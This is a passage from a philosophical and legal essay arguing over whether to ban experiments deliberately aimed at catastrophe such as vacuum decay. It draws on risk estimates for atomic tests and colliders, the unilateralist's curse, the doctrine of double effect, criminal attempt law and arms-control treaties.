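Almost nothing could be shown to meet the limit of 10⁻¹⁵. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the total risk stays below that limit only if the chance of disaster would be less than one in a trillion even when the argument failed. Kent anticipates the complaint that his limits are "impossibly Utopian", and replies that nobody has tried very hard to meet them. He adds that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary runs could almost certainly have lowered the bounds for Brookhaven a good deal. This seems right, but the lowered bounds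 could still have been above 10⁻¹⁵.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. The one-in-a-trillion attempt would pass easily on the uncorrected estimate, but would be borderline after the correction for model error. Kent finds the test unpersuasive, because an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

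### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists on the Manhattan Project made a calculation of this kind that later physicists could check. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Robert Oppenheimer travelled to discuss this with Arthur Compton, and that they decided they needed further experiments to rule it out. Hans Bethe estimated that the bomb would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure. But when the first bomb went off in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

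The surviving calculation is in a report Teller wrote the following year with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. It compares how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would cool. A reaction can spread only if the heating is faster. The air would cool because hot electrons give off X-rays, which pass through it and carry energy away.

Without measurements, the three men chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They estimated the chance of fusion from the full size of the nuclei, and assumed that every reaction released as much useful energy as the most productive one. Even so, they calculated that energy would be lost faster than it was gained at every temperature. They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". It fell as the temperature rose, and the report's abstract, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite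 the Atmosphere?*, gives its lowest value as about 1.6.

The factor of 1.6 applied at around 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. The margin was far larger at temperatures a bomb could reach. As Kent notes, the report still mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and called for further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

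Later work supported the conclusion. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions. The experimenters, who had not been told what the data were for, found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb without igniting the atmosphere.

The report left out the reaction in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, bomb tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. This reaction had nothing to do with ignition, but it was a large-scale effect of bombs on nitrogen, which was the report's subject. Exaggerating the known dangers protects a calculation against bad data but not against a process that nobody has thought of, which is what went wrong in the Castle Bravo test eight years after the report.

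Compton's remembered figure of three in a million has even less support than the earlier account suggested. In 2000, Bethe told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. An invented figure can therefore be quoted for decades as if someone had calculated it.

### Assessors with a stake in the answer

Reviewers are more likely to miss errors in an argument they want to be right. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Posner charged that the four physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider had a strong interest in seeing the experiments go ahead. He proposed a federal board with the power to forbid research that posed an undue risk to human survival.

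Kapusta, a nuclear theorist, defends the reviewers. He says that, to his knowledge, the two experimentalists had never belonged to the same collaboration and the two theorists had never written a paper together before the review. He adds that physicists enjoy challenging each other's work. The lack of past collaboration is evidence against collusion, but Posner didn't allege collusion, and reviewers who had never worked together could still all want the collider to run.

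The second point is stronger, because other physicists did find mistakes. Dar and colleagues found a gap in the argument from the Moon, and Kent got the reviewers to withdraw their claim about the safety margin. But Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorization again, although he understood that the government had authorized the collider partly on the strength of the original report. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

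Kapusta's history contains a case that supports Posner more strongly. In the 1970s, physicists at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory wondered whether their accelerator, the Bevalac, might create a super-dense form of matter that would swallow the Earth. Bernard Harvey, an associate director of the laboratory, recruited a committee and sat on it himself. It met for a day and a half in January 1978 and agreed unanimously that no special precautions were necessary. Its report was one page long, and when Kapusta asked the director's office for a copy decades later, the office had no record of one. The committee's reasons were respectable and similar to those physicists gave for later machines, but no outsider had a chance to test them.

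Critics can be biased too. Johnson (2009), discussing the Large Hadron Collider as a problem for judges, says that every potential expert witness has a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in not being killed by a black hole. As a remedy, Posner and Ord and colleagues both take up the physicist Francesco Calogero's proposal to appoint a blue team, which tries to assess the risk objectively, and a red team, which tries to prove that the experiment is dangerous. Kapusta thinks this makes sense for lawyers and the public, though he knows of no professional physicist who is truly worried that an experiment could end the world.

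A ban based on an experiment's aim would reduce the damage from a biased estimate of the odds, since no estimate could exempt an experiment. Bias could still affect decisions, though, because independent experts would have to judge how much harm a successful run would cause, and they might have their own interests in the answer.

### The case for trusting some estimates

Some arguments are more likely to be flawed than others. Ord and colleagues accept that some very low probabilities are reliable, since lotteries depend on them. The error rates they collected come mostly from medicine and biology, and are a poor guide to physics that thousands of people have tested. For example, in 1979 two physicists at Livermore, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated what it would take to ignite a self-sustaining reaction in the oceans. The water would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy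 form of hydrogen, as it has, and the bomb would have to yield 20 million megatons. Only an enormous error in their calculation would make the danger real.

A second difficulty is that P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" of its value for the Large Hadron Collider. With the reported estimate fixed at 10⁻¹² and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000, the answer depends almost entirely on that guess:

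| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster | Expected saving from preventing one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | $80 billion |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁹ | $80 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2 × 10⁻¹² | $160,000 |

Spending $10 million on inspectors is worthwhile only if the guessed probability is above about one in eight million. It is hard to see how anyone could show whether the true probability is above or below that figure. An opponent of the ban can fairly complain that its supporters have replaced one unreliable number with another.

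The guess need not be completely arbitrary, though. If an argument fails, we still have whatever we had reason to believe without it. Someone who found a mistake in the 1946 report would still have known that nitrogen nuclei repel each other strongly and are hard to fuse. Most mistakes are also harmless. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, but mainly through rounding and copying errors. So a flaw in a safety argument will usually leave the experiment as safe as before.

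Finally, model error affects everything people do. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so a rule that forbade every action with an imperfect safety argument would forbid everything. Ord and colleagues reply that since there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to cause a disaster, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but the balance is less exact for new medicines or large colliders. These still have possible benefits to weigh against the risk. Kent allows that basic research has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and this chance might not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵.

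### Better assessment or a ban

The formula has no term for the experimenters' intent, so an accident and a deliberate attempt with the same three inputs have the same probability. For most dangerous research, then, the natural response to model error is better risk assessment. Red teams would help, and so would Kent's suggestion that people with no stake in an experiment should agree on an acceptable risk well before anyone builds it.

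Assessors can also look for separate arguments that would not all fail together. Ord and colleagues praise a review of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. It argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that any which survived and lost their charge would have destroyed dense stars long ago. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, would all be flawed only one time in a million. Real arguments are less independent than that, because they often rely on the same physics.

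A careful risk assessment is worth the effort when the experiment is useful, as with a collider that could go on to produce years of data. Assessing an attempt to end the universe could at best lead to permission for something with almost no value, so the sensible course is to refuse it without an assessment.

An experiment's aim can also affect the inputs to its risk estimate. Natural collisions are evidence that a collider is safe, but not that a competent attempt to trigger vacuum decay would fail. If the calculation that such an attempt must fail were wrong, the chance of disaster might be higher than one in a million. The case for distrusting a very low estimate is strong here, and an estimate of one in a trillion should not be accepted as a defence.

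The argument from model error is much weaker for hopeless attempts. Suppose someone tries to destroy the universe by clapping. We have no more reason to think that clapping would do it than that keeping still would, so model error cancels out, as it does for the pencil, and we can trust an estimate far below one in a trillion. The ban would still forbid the attempt, so its supporters need a reason that doesn't depend on the estimate being unreliable.

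## What the aim adds to the case for a ban

Suppose two experiments each have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. One uses a collider to collect data about particles, and the other is meant to start vacuum decay. With eight billion people alive, the expected death toll of each is 8,000. If the estimates are right, it isn't obvious why the law should treat the experiments differently because one team wants the disaster. Supporters of the ban have several answers, but most are partly about risk, so they give little reason to ban an attempt that carries essentially none, such as trying to destroy the universe by clapping.

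### What experimenters do after a failure

People who want an outcome tend to try again when they don't get it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel treats this as the essence of aiming in *The Limits of Objectivity* (Tanner Lectures on Human Values). Someone whose action is guided by a goal has to adjust when they drift off course, but nobody adjusts an action to preserve a mere side effect. A team that is trying to cause vacuum decay and gets a null result will look for the fault and correct it.

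Even philosophers who doubt that intentions make actions wrong accept that intentions help predict harm. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, reports that T. M. Scanlon, a leading doubter, grants them "predictive significance". If a man breaks a promise to hurt someone, his intention is a warning about what he may do next.

Persistence alone can make a small chance large. If 100,000 independent attempts each have a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

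1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

A machine that fired once an hour would make that many attempts in under twelve years.

This sum is correct only if the attempts succeed or fail independently, and attempts to trigger vacuum decay may not. If the laws of physics rule the decay out, every attempt will fail for the same reason. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines two machines. One destroys the world by lottery, with a chance of one in a billion each time it runs, and the other destroys it if the Judeo-Christian God exists. Running the first machine a thousand times would raise the risk to about one in a million. Running the second again would add no risk, because the first run would have settled whether that God exists.

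Most estimates combine both kinds of uncertainty. Let q again be the chance that the catastrophe is possible, and r the chance that one attempt triggers it if so. The total risk from n attempts is q[1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]. In each row below, a single attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success:

| Chance that the catastrophe is possible (q) | Chance per attempt, if possible (r) | Total risk from 100,000 attempts |
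|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in a million | 9.5% |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 6.3% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | Certain | 0.0001% |

The total cannot exceed q, however long the experimenters keep going. Much of the doubt about vacuum decay is about the physics, so the 9.5% is probably too high.

Plotters differ from other physicists in trying to improve their odds, not in repeating their experiments. The physicists at Brookhaven planned billions of collisions, and none of them wanted a disaster. Suppose the decay is possible and each redesign doubles the chance of triggering it, starting from one in a million. Seventeen attempts then have a combined chance of about 12.5%, which is higher than the chance from 100,000 attempts with an unchanged machine. Some improvement seems feasible, because a team could in principle measure how many Higgs bosons it had brought together and work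 towards the thousand or so that it needs.

An opponent can reply that this calls for a better risk estimate. If a team is likely to make many improved attempts, the assessor should estimate the risk of the whole series, and then the aim adds nothing further. Nagel's point is also about what aiming means, so it isn't evidence of how persistent real plotters would be, and some would surely give up after one expensive failure. I think the reply is mostly right. The ban's advantage is practical, because a regulator who judged each application separately might approve all the early attempts, while the ban would stop the first one.

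### Nothing to weigh against the danger

A collider produces knowledge whether or not it causes a disaster, while an experiment designed to cause one may produce nothing else of value. The dominance argument depended on this difference, which also explains why two experiments with the same risk can deserve different treatment when that risk is low. At a risk of one in a million, valuing each life at $10 million as before, the collider's data would have to be worth more than $80 billion, so a regulator who took the estimate seriously would probably forbid both experiments. At one in a trillion, the expected loss is only $80,000. Almost any useful collider would produce data worth more than that, but the risk would still be unjustified for an attempt with no benefit.

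The aim also limits what precautions can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Walzer's argument that people who foresee harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to keep the harm small. A collider team can do this by running at lower energy for a while or building in a shutdown, and still get most of its data. Someone who wants to destroy the universe can't make the attempt safer without making it less likely to succeed, so any safety condition a regulator set would amount to a refusal.

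But an experiment can lack benefit without aiming at disaster. Suppose a billionaire builds a collider to entertain party guests and throws the data away. If it carries a one-in-a-trillion risk of ending the world, the case for banning it is nearly as strong as the case for banning a deliberate attempt to end the world with the same chance of success, and a rule against dangerous experiments that have no benefit would cover both.

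That rule is hard to apply because somebody has to decide which research is pointless. Physicists disagree about the value of new colliders, and a panel of officials would be worse placed to judge it. The ban avoids most of these disputes because it covers only a small class of experiments, which usually have no plausible benefit. On this reasoning, the aim matters only as a sign that the benefit is missing, and a regulator who could measure benefits directly wouldn't need to consider it.

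### Ten groups and one mistake

Some experiments could affect everyone but need only one willing group. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the problem this creates. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, partly for hunting. Many other people could have done the same, and it took only one who thought that a few rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

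In the model, N groups could each carry out some project. Each group estimates the project's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the project is in fact harmful, and each group has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of ten groups has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead with the project, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. It arises even when all the groups mean well and none is biased towards acting, because the decision effectively belongs to whichever group has the most optimistic estimate.

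The 40% is the chance of an attempt, and the chance of a catastrophe may be far smaller. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, having ten such groups instead of one raises the overall risk from about one in 20 million to about one in 2 million.

The figure also depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. Ten teams of physicists who have read the same papers may all be right or all be wrong, and if they always err together, the chance of an attempt stays at 5%. Careful groups can also correct for the curse. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that in one version with four groups, each should go ahead only if the project looks good by a margin as large as the typical error in its own estimate. The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* criticizes the common belief that the curse affects agents of every kind. But lawmakers can't assume that everyone will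 make this correction, and the people most tempted to act alone seem the least likely to make it.

All of this also applies to experiments that don't aim at harm. Austin wanted some hunting and a touch of home, and the damage was a side effect. The aim matters because a ban limited to experiments meant to cause harm is less likely to stop something good. A rule that held every scientist to the majority's opinion would stop some people who were right. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues presumably thought he shouldn't, and they admit that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes that view in its title. A group that sets out to kill everyone is much less likely than Ellsberg to be doing good. If it had a good argument,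 such as the one about Boltzmann brains, it could keep trying to persuade people, because we could still change our minds after a mistaken refusal but not after a successful attempt.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks that ordinary institutions often keep the curse under control. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it to the next stage, since later tests exist to catch the danger. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. An attempt to trigger vacuum decay would fall into all three categories, and there would be no later stage of testing. A legal ban could supply the missing institution, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that national laws can recreate the curse among countries, because the government most favourable to the project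 may let it go ahead. The curse is therefore a better argument for an international ban than for a national one.

### Whether aiming at catastrophe is wrong in itself

Many people would feel that the attempt is wrong whatever its chance of success, simply because of what the experimenters are trying to do. The best-known theory behind this feeling is the doctrine of double effect, which judges intended harm more strictly than foreseen harm. In one traditional version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, an act with a bad effect is permissible only if

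- the act itself is good or at least morally neutral;
- the agent doesn't will the bad effect, and would avoid it if the good effect could come about without it;
- the good effect doesn't come about by means of the bad one;
- the good effect is desirable enough to compensate for the bad.

A collider could meet all four conditions if its data were valuable and its risk small enough, but an experiment designed to end the world fails the second condition no matter how small its risk is.

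The doctrine needs an explanation of why intending a harm should be worse than foreseeing it. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argues that the extra wrong is an offensive presumption that the victim is "available for one's purposes". This fits the terror bomber, who uses civilians' deaths to frighten their government, and it would fit someone who released a plague to force a surrender. It does little to explain any extra wrong in the vacuum trigger, which uses nobody. Quinn's version isn't absolute either. It allows people to be harmed in this way if the benefit is large enough, though the benefit must be larger than for foreseen harm, so a supporter of the ban who relied on it would still have to weigh benefits.

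Nagel's explanation fits the trigger better. He imagines a driver whose friends are badly hurt in a crash. The driver's only hope of getting a car is to twist a child's arm until the child's grandmother gives up the keys. If the arm didn't hurt, the driver would have to twist harder, so the pain that makes the child want the twisting to stop is the driver's reason to continue. Nagel describes this as "swimming head-on against the normative current", because evil ought to repel us and the driver is aiming at it. The builders of a vacuum trigger would also be aiming at evil, and would treat each sign that the universe might survive as a fault to fix.

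Nagel admits that this leaves the question of justification open. The driver could say that the friends' rescue guides the action and that the child's pain is only a step towards it. Nagel concludes that the personal and impersonal points of view conflict here, with no natural resolution. This conflict matters less for the ban than for the driver, because few people who want to end the world are trying to save someone by doing so.

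McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, defends the moral relevance of intention but thinks critics have probably reduced double effect to a minority position. He quotes two arguments from Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the first, a bomber pilot asks whether he may bomb a military target next to a children's hospital. Thomson thinks it would be bizarre to answer that this depends on what he would intend, because he ought to be looking at the target, the hospital and the war, not at himself. In the second, a man named Alfred wants his dying wife dead and buys what he believes is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks that surely he may give it to her.

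In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon argues that the doctrine seems plausible because people use moral principles both to decide what to do and to judge how someone else decided. The terror bomber's reasoning is faulty, because he treats frightening the public as a justification for killing civilians. But according to Scanlon, the raid is wrong because no such justification exists, whatever the pilot is thinking. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, considers Scanlon's wider theory a viable alternative to the doctrine but accepts that his critique may overlook the doctrine's practical use.

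McMahan replies that people who want to act rightly usually form their intentions after deciding what is permissible, so while deciding they have no intention to examine. A pilot who already means to kill the children can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs in order to kill them, and the answer is no. McMahan says that Alfred may give his wife the medicine, but not in order to kill her. Bystanders should still encourage him to give it, since she will live. Lillehammer adds that most of the debate concerns people who intend harm as a means to something good, and neglects people who want the harm for its own sake. His example is someone who reveals an embarrassing but true story about a friend purely to humiliate him. It is hard to explain what is wrong with this without mentioning the reason for doing it. Someone who wanted the universe to end for its own sake would be a similar case,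 but someone who wanted to end suffering or satisfy their curiosity would not.

On Scanlon's view, an attempt with a real chance of success is still wrong, because it exposes everyone to a danger that nothing justifies. The two sides disagree about hopeless attempts. Clapping to destroy the universe endangers no one, so on Scanlon's account it reveals something unpleasant about the person but breaks no rule. Double effect isn't much help either, since Nagel describes the doctrine as a limit on intentionally maltreating someone, and it is hard to say whom the clapping maltreats. A supporter can answer that trying to kill people wrongs them even when they are in no danger, and criminal law does punish some attempts that could never have worked. That view seems reasonable, but many careful people reject it, and a ban resting on it alone would be hard to defend to them.

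### Rules and interested judges

A legislature can adopt the ban without settling any of this. A rule may be good because people who follow it do better overall than people who judge each case for themselves, even if the rule is sometimes wrong. Someone who agrees with Thomson and Scanlon about the bomber could support the ban for that reason.

Case-by-case judgement is least reliable when the judges have something to gain. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that people can protect themselves by forming moral resolutions in advance. In a war or after a terrorist attack, they may be tempted by policies such as torture that they would have recognised as wrong when calmer. Scientists defending a project face a milder form of the same pressure. Armstrong describes how researchers who had made flu viruses more dangerous answered their critics with internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with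 similar priorities, and general remarks about the value of knowledge. He says those methods suit ordinary research but were not designed for small chances of enormous harm.

Yudkowsky gives a different reason to argue about rules. A speaker at a conference on catastrophic risks estimated at least a one in 1,000 chance that the Large Hadron Collider's safety case was flawed and, if it was, at least a one in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world. Yudkowsky thought that the worry was legitimate but that the numbers had no basis. He thought they made weak reasoning look authoritative and made it seem that one more paper might settle the matter, although no paper could rule out its own mistakes. He proposed debating a general rule that would ban physics experiments whose safety nobody can prove with certainty, because people would then think of all the other experiments the rule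 would have stopped.

He expected that test to count against banning colliders, and it does, but it favours a ban on experiments designed to cause a catastrophe. The general rule would have deprived us of radium and the Large Hadron Collider, whereas it is hard to name a valuable past experiment that the narrow rule would have stopped.

A fixed rule still requires judgement. Scanlon points out that moral principles rarely work as simple commands, because applying them takes judgement about exceptions. Under this ban, people would argue about an experiment's aim rather than its odds of causing a catastrophe. A laboratory that wanted to go ahead would insist that it only wanted data, instead of commissioning low estimates of the risk. That claim would at least be easier to check than an estimate of one in a trillion.

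The rule might also be wrong in some unforeseen case, and a legislature could then amend it. Amending it would be slow and would require the agreement of people outside the laboratory. That would be a serious drawback in an emergency, but it is hard to think of an emergency that would require an experiment designed to cause a catastrophe.

### A careless experiment and a hopeless plot

The objection that worries me most is that the ban directs attention to the wrong people. A careless laboratory's experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally killing everyone carries 8,000 expected deaths, while a plot with a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so on purpose carries 0.008. For a plot to kill everyone by clapping, the figure is effectively zero. Anyone who wants to protect people should deal with the laboratory first.

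This conclusion holds even if intentions matter. McMahan imagines that we could save either 100 people from a murderer who would push them off a cliff, or 101 others from accidentally falling off one. McMahan would save the 101, provided that the murderer would be locked up afterwards. He would even prevent 100 accidental deaths and one broken leg rather than 100 murders. If the malice of 100 murders doesn't outweigh a broken leg, the malice of a hopeless plot can hardly outweigh 8,000 expected deaths.

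McMahan's proviso matters because plotters who remain free may try again with a better machine. But that possibility makes the plot more important only if a better machine could work, so a legislature worried about another attempt would again be considering risk.

The best reply is that a government can have both rules. The risk-based rule would require a careless laboratory to take precautions or stop. The ban would apply to any experiment designed to cause a catastrophe, including a competently planned one whose designers had estimated a very low chance of success. An experiment would have to satisfy both rules, so neither would weaken the other. Adopting the ban wouldn't commit a government to the view that plots are a bigger threat than carelessness, just as having a law against murder doesn't commit it to the view that murder is a bigger threat than dangerous driving.

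The ban and the rule about risk would still compete for inspectors and money. Preventing the careless experiment is worth a million times as much as preventing the one-in-a-trillion plot, so nearly all the effort should go into preventing accidents. The ban would justify an extra question on a funding or licensing form, but perhaps not an agency with its own staff. A government that could enforce only one of the two should choose the rule about risk.

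## Laws that forbid an aim whatever its chance of success

A rule against attempts that will almost certainly fail would have precedents. Criminal courts convict people of attempts that could never have worked, and some arms treaties permit or forbid materials according to their intended use. Nobody wrote these laws with vacuum decay in mind, but they show how legislators and judges have dealt with hopeless plots and false claims about purpose.

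### Convicting people of the impossible

In criminal law, an impossible attempt is one that could not have succeeded in the circumstances, such as trying to pick an empty pocket. England's leading case is *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986). A man had offered Shivpuri £1,000 to receive a suitcase of smuggled drugs and pass the packages on. After his arrest, Shivpuri admitted that he had believed the drugs were heroin or cannabis, but analysts found that the powder was snuff or something like it. A jury convicted him of attempting to deal in a controlled drug, and the House of Lords upheld the conviction.

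Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, people who intend to commit an offence and do something "more than merely preparatory" to it are guilty of an attempt, even if the facts made the offence impossible. A year before Shivpuri's case, the Lords had cleared a Mrs Ryan, who bought a cheap video recorder in the false belief that it was stolen, because the purchase was "objectively innocent". Lord Bridge, who had written one of the majority opinions in her case, said in Shivpuri's that the decision had been wrong. He reasoned that any failed attempt is objectively innocent, since no offence takes place. If a man stabs a bolster believing it is his sleeping enemy, only his intention distinguishes him from someone damaging his own bedding.

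The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, reaches the same result in section 5.01. Under that section, courts judge defendants by the circumstances as the defendants believed them to be. For crimes defined by a result, such as murder, defendants are guilty of attempt if they do anything with the purpose of causing that result, or believing that it will follow without further action from them. The official commentary, quoted in *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, explains that "the proper focus of attention is the actor's disposition", not the danger of the act.

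A person's disposition matters because someone who fails may try again with better tools. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building, but it used a strain made for animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have died. Two years later its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The usual reason for punishing impossible attempts is therefore still risk, but the risk comes from the person and can remain after the act has proved harmless.

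Unlike Shivpuri, who was wrong about what a powder was, someone trying to end the universe might be wrong about the laws of nature. Courts have also dealt with mistakes more like this. In 1993 a New Jersey appeal court upheld the attempted-murder conviction of a prisoner with HIV who had bitten a guard. It held that it didn't matter whether a bite could transmit the virus, because the prisoner had meant to kill.

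### A doomsday machine as attempted murder

If a private team switches on a vacuum trigger because it wants everyone to die, existing law is as strict as the proposed ban. Under section 5.01 and the English Act, this is attempted murder even if the vacuum is perfectly stable, and an estimated one-in-a-trillion chance of success would be no defence.

Section 5.01 is less strict about people who don't want the deaths. A team that builds the best trigger it can while hoping for a null result has no purpose of killing anyone, and because it expects to fail, it doesn't believe that deaths will follow. Section 5.01 therefore seems not to apply, whereas the ban would, because it depends on the machine's design. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove the lesser charge of reckless endangerment, because the Code requires a person to disregard a substantial risk, and a one-in-a-trillion risk is hard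 to call substantial.

In 1993 England's Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform, proposed treating people as intending a result if they know that achieving some other purpose would cause it in the ordinary course of events. This would address the closeness problem by covering a builder who claims to have wanted only a tiny bubble of true vacuum. The odds of success would be irrelevant, because the test depends only on what the builder knows would follow from success. Parliament has not enacted the proposal.

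Attempt law can also apply too late. In 1996 the English Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had lurked in a school lavatory and left behind a rucksack containing a knife, rope and masking tape. The judges thought he had prepared to seize a child but had not yet tried to. By that standard, police might have to wait until a team was about to switch on its trigger. Under the Model Penal Code they could act earlier, because possessing equipment specially designed for a crime can count as a "substantial step" towards it. Conspiracy law applies earlier still. In England, two people who agree to commit murder are guilty of conspiracy even if the murder is impossible.

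### The exception for inherently unlikely attempts

Section 5.05(2) of the Model Penal Code makes an exception for attempts so inherently unlikely to succeed that neither the conduct nor the person presents a public danger serious enough to justify the normal grade of offence. The court must convict the person of a less serious crime or, in extreme cases, may dismiss the prosecution. The standard example is someone who tries to kill an enemy by sticking pins in a doll.

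Arkansas turned the exception into a full defence. Under the text in PocketLaw's *Mitigation — Affirmative defense*, the defence applies if the conduct was inherently unlikely to end in a crime and neither the conduct nor the defendant is dangerous enough to justify liability.

England has no such exception and relies on prosecutors' common sense. Before the 1981 Act, the Law Commission considered a man who takes his own umbrella from a stand, thinking it is somebody else's and meaning to steal it. It accepted that he would be guilty in theory but thought it unrealistic to expect a prosecution. It said the same about a buyer who wrongly believes that cheap goods are stolen. Prosecutors then charged such a buyer, Mrs Ryan, and Lord Bridge remarked in the House of Lords that her case had proved the prediction wrong.

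Section 5.05(2) would clearly fit someone who tries to destroy the universe by clapping and shows no interest in other methods. A team with a machine meant to trigger vacuum decay is harder to classify. Its lawyers would argue that one chance in a trillion is inherently unlikely. Prosecutors would reply that the team is dangerous even if the machine is not, because people with that much money and skill who want to kill everyone might turn to viruses. The judge would probably hear physicists argue about the odds, which the ban is meant to avoid.

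The ban could keep the exception for hopeless attempts without letting the odds affect licensing, where they matter most. A regulator would refuse to license any experiment designed to cause a catastrophe, whatever its estimated chance of success. A court could still consider how hopeless an attempt was when deciding whether to punish the person who made it.

### Treaties that forbid by purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The convention has no list of forbidden germs, so a vaccine laboratory may keep a little anthrax, though an army may not keep a tonne of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine,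 and their types and quantities fit that purpose. It therefore prohibits keeping chlorine to fill shells, even though a waterworks may keep the same chemical to treat water.

Neither test depends on the weapon's chance of working. A government that stockpiled a germ for military use would be in breach even if the germ could not have harmed anyone. Both conventions also require governments to outlaw the same conduct by private people on their territory. In the United States, anyone who develops a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. An engineered pandemic is thus the one catastrophic experiment that laws based on purpose already cover fairly well.

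The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention comes closest to covering vacuum decay. It defines environmental modification as changing the dynamics, composition or structure of the Earth or of outer space by deliberately manipulating natural processes, and vacuum decay would certainly change the structure of outer space. But the convention forbids only "military or any other hostile use" against another member state, and it expressly protects peaceful uses. It would probably cover a government that built a vacuum trigger as a weapon, but a physicist who built one out of curiosity, or out of pity for Boltzmann brains, could fairly argue that the use was not hostile.

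The convention is weaker than attempt law in another respect. It applies to techniques "having widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", so it may not cover a technique that is almost certain to do nothing. A lawyer could reply that the words describe what the technique does when it works, but the text doesn't settle this.

Nuclear test bans avoid arguments about purpose by forbidding the explosions themselves. The 1963 treaty forbids governments to carry out a nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The 1996 treaty, which is not yet in force, extends the ban to underground explosions. A full-scale atmospheric test of Teller's Sundial would break the 1963 treaty whether he called it a deterrent, an experiment or a way to dig a harbour. Inspectors need only detect the explosion, which is fairly easy with seismometers and air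 samples.

The 1963 treaty also bans useful nuclear explosions. Using a nuclear bomb to push an asteroid off course would breach it, even if the asteroid were about to hit the Earth. Governments could accept this because nuclear explosions have few peaceful uses. Accelerators and computers have many, so banning the equipment for a doomsday experiment would prevent far more useful work.

### Would present law stop a private experiment?

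No law appears to forbid experiments designed to cause a catastrophe as such. The Genocide Convention punishes attempts, but only attempts to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", and someone who wants to kill everybody isn't choosing victims by group. For a privately run, non-military experiment, the position is roughly this:

| Experiment | Law most likely to apply |
|---|---|
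| Releasing a virus built to kill most people | Biological weapons offences, attempted murder |
| Running a vacuum trigger in order to kill everyone | Attempted murder, conspiracy to murder |
| Running a vacuum trigger in the hope that it fails | Probably none |
| Nested simulations meant to kill everyone by crashing the universe | Attempted murder in theory, though a court might dismiss the charge |

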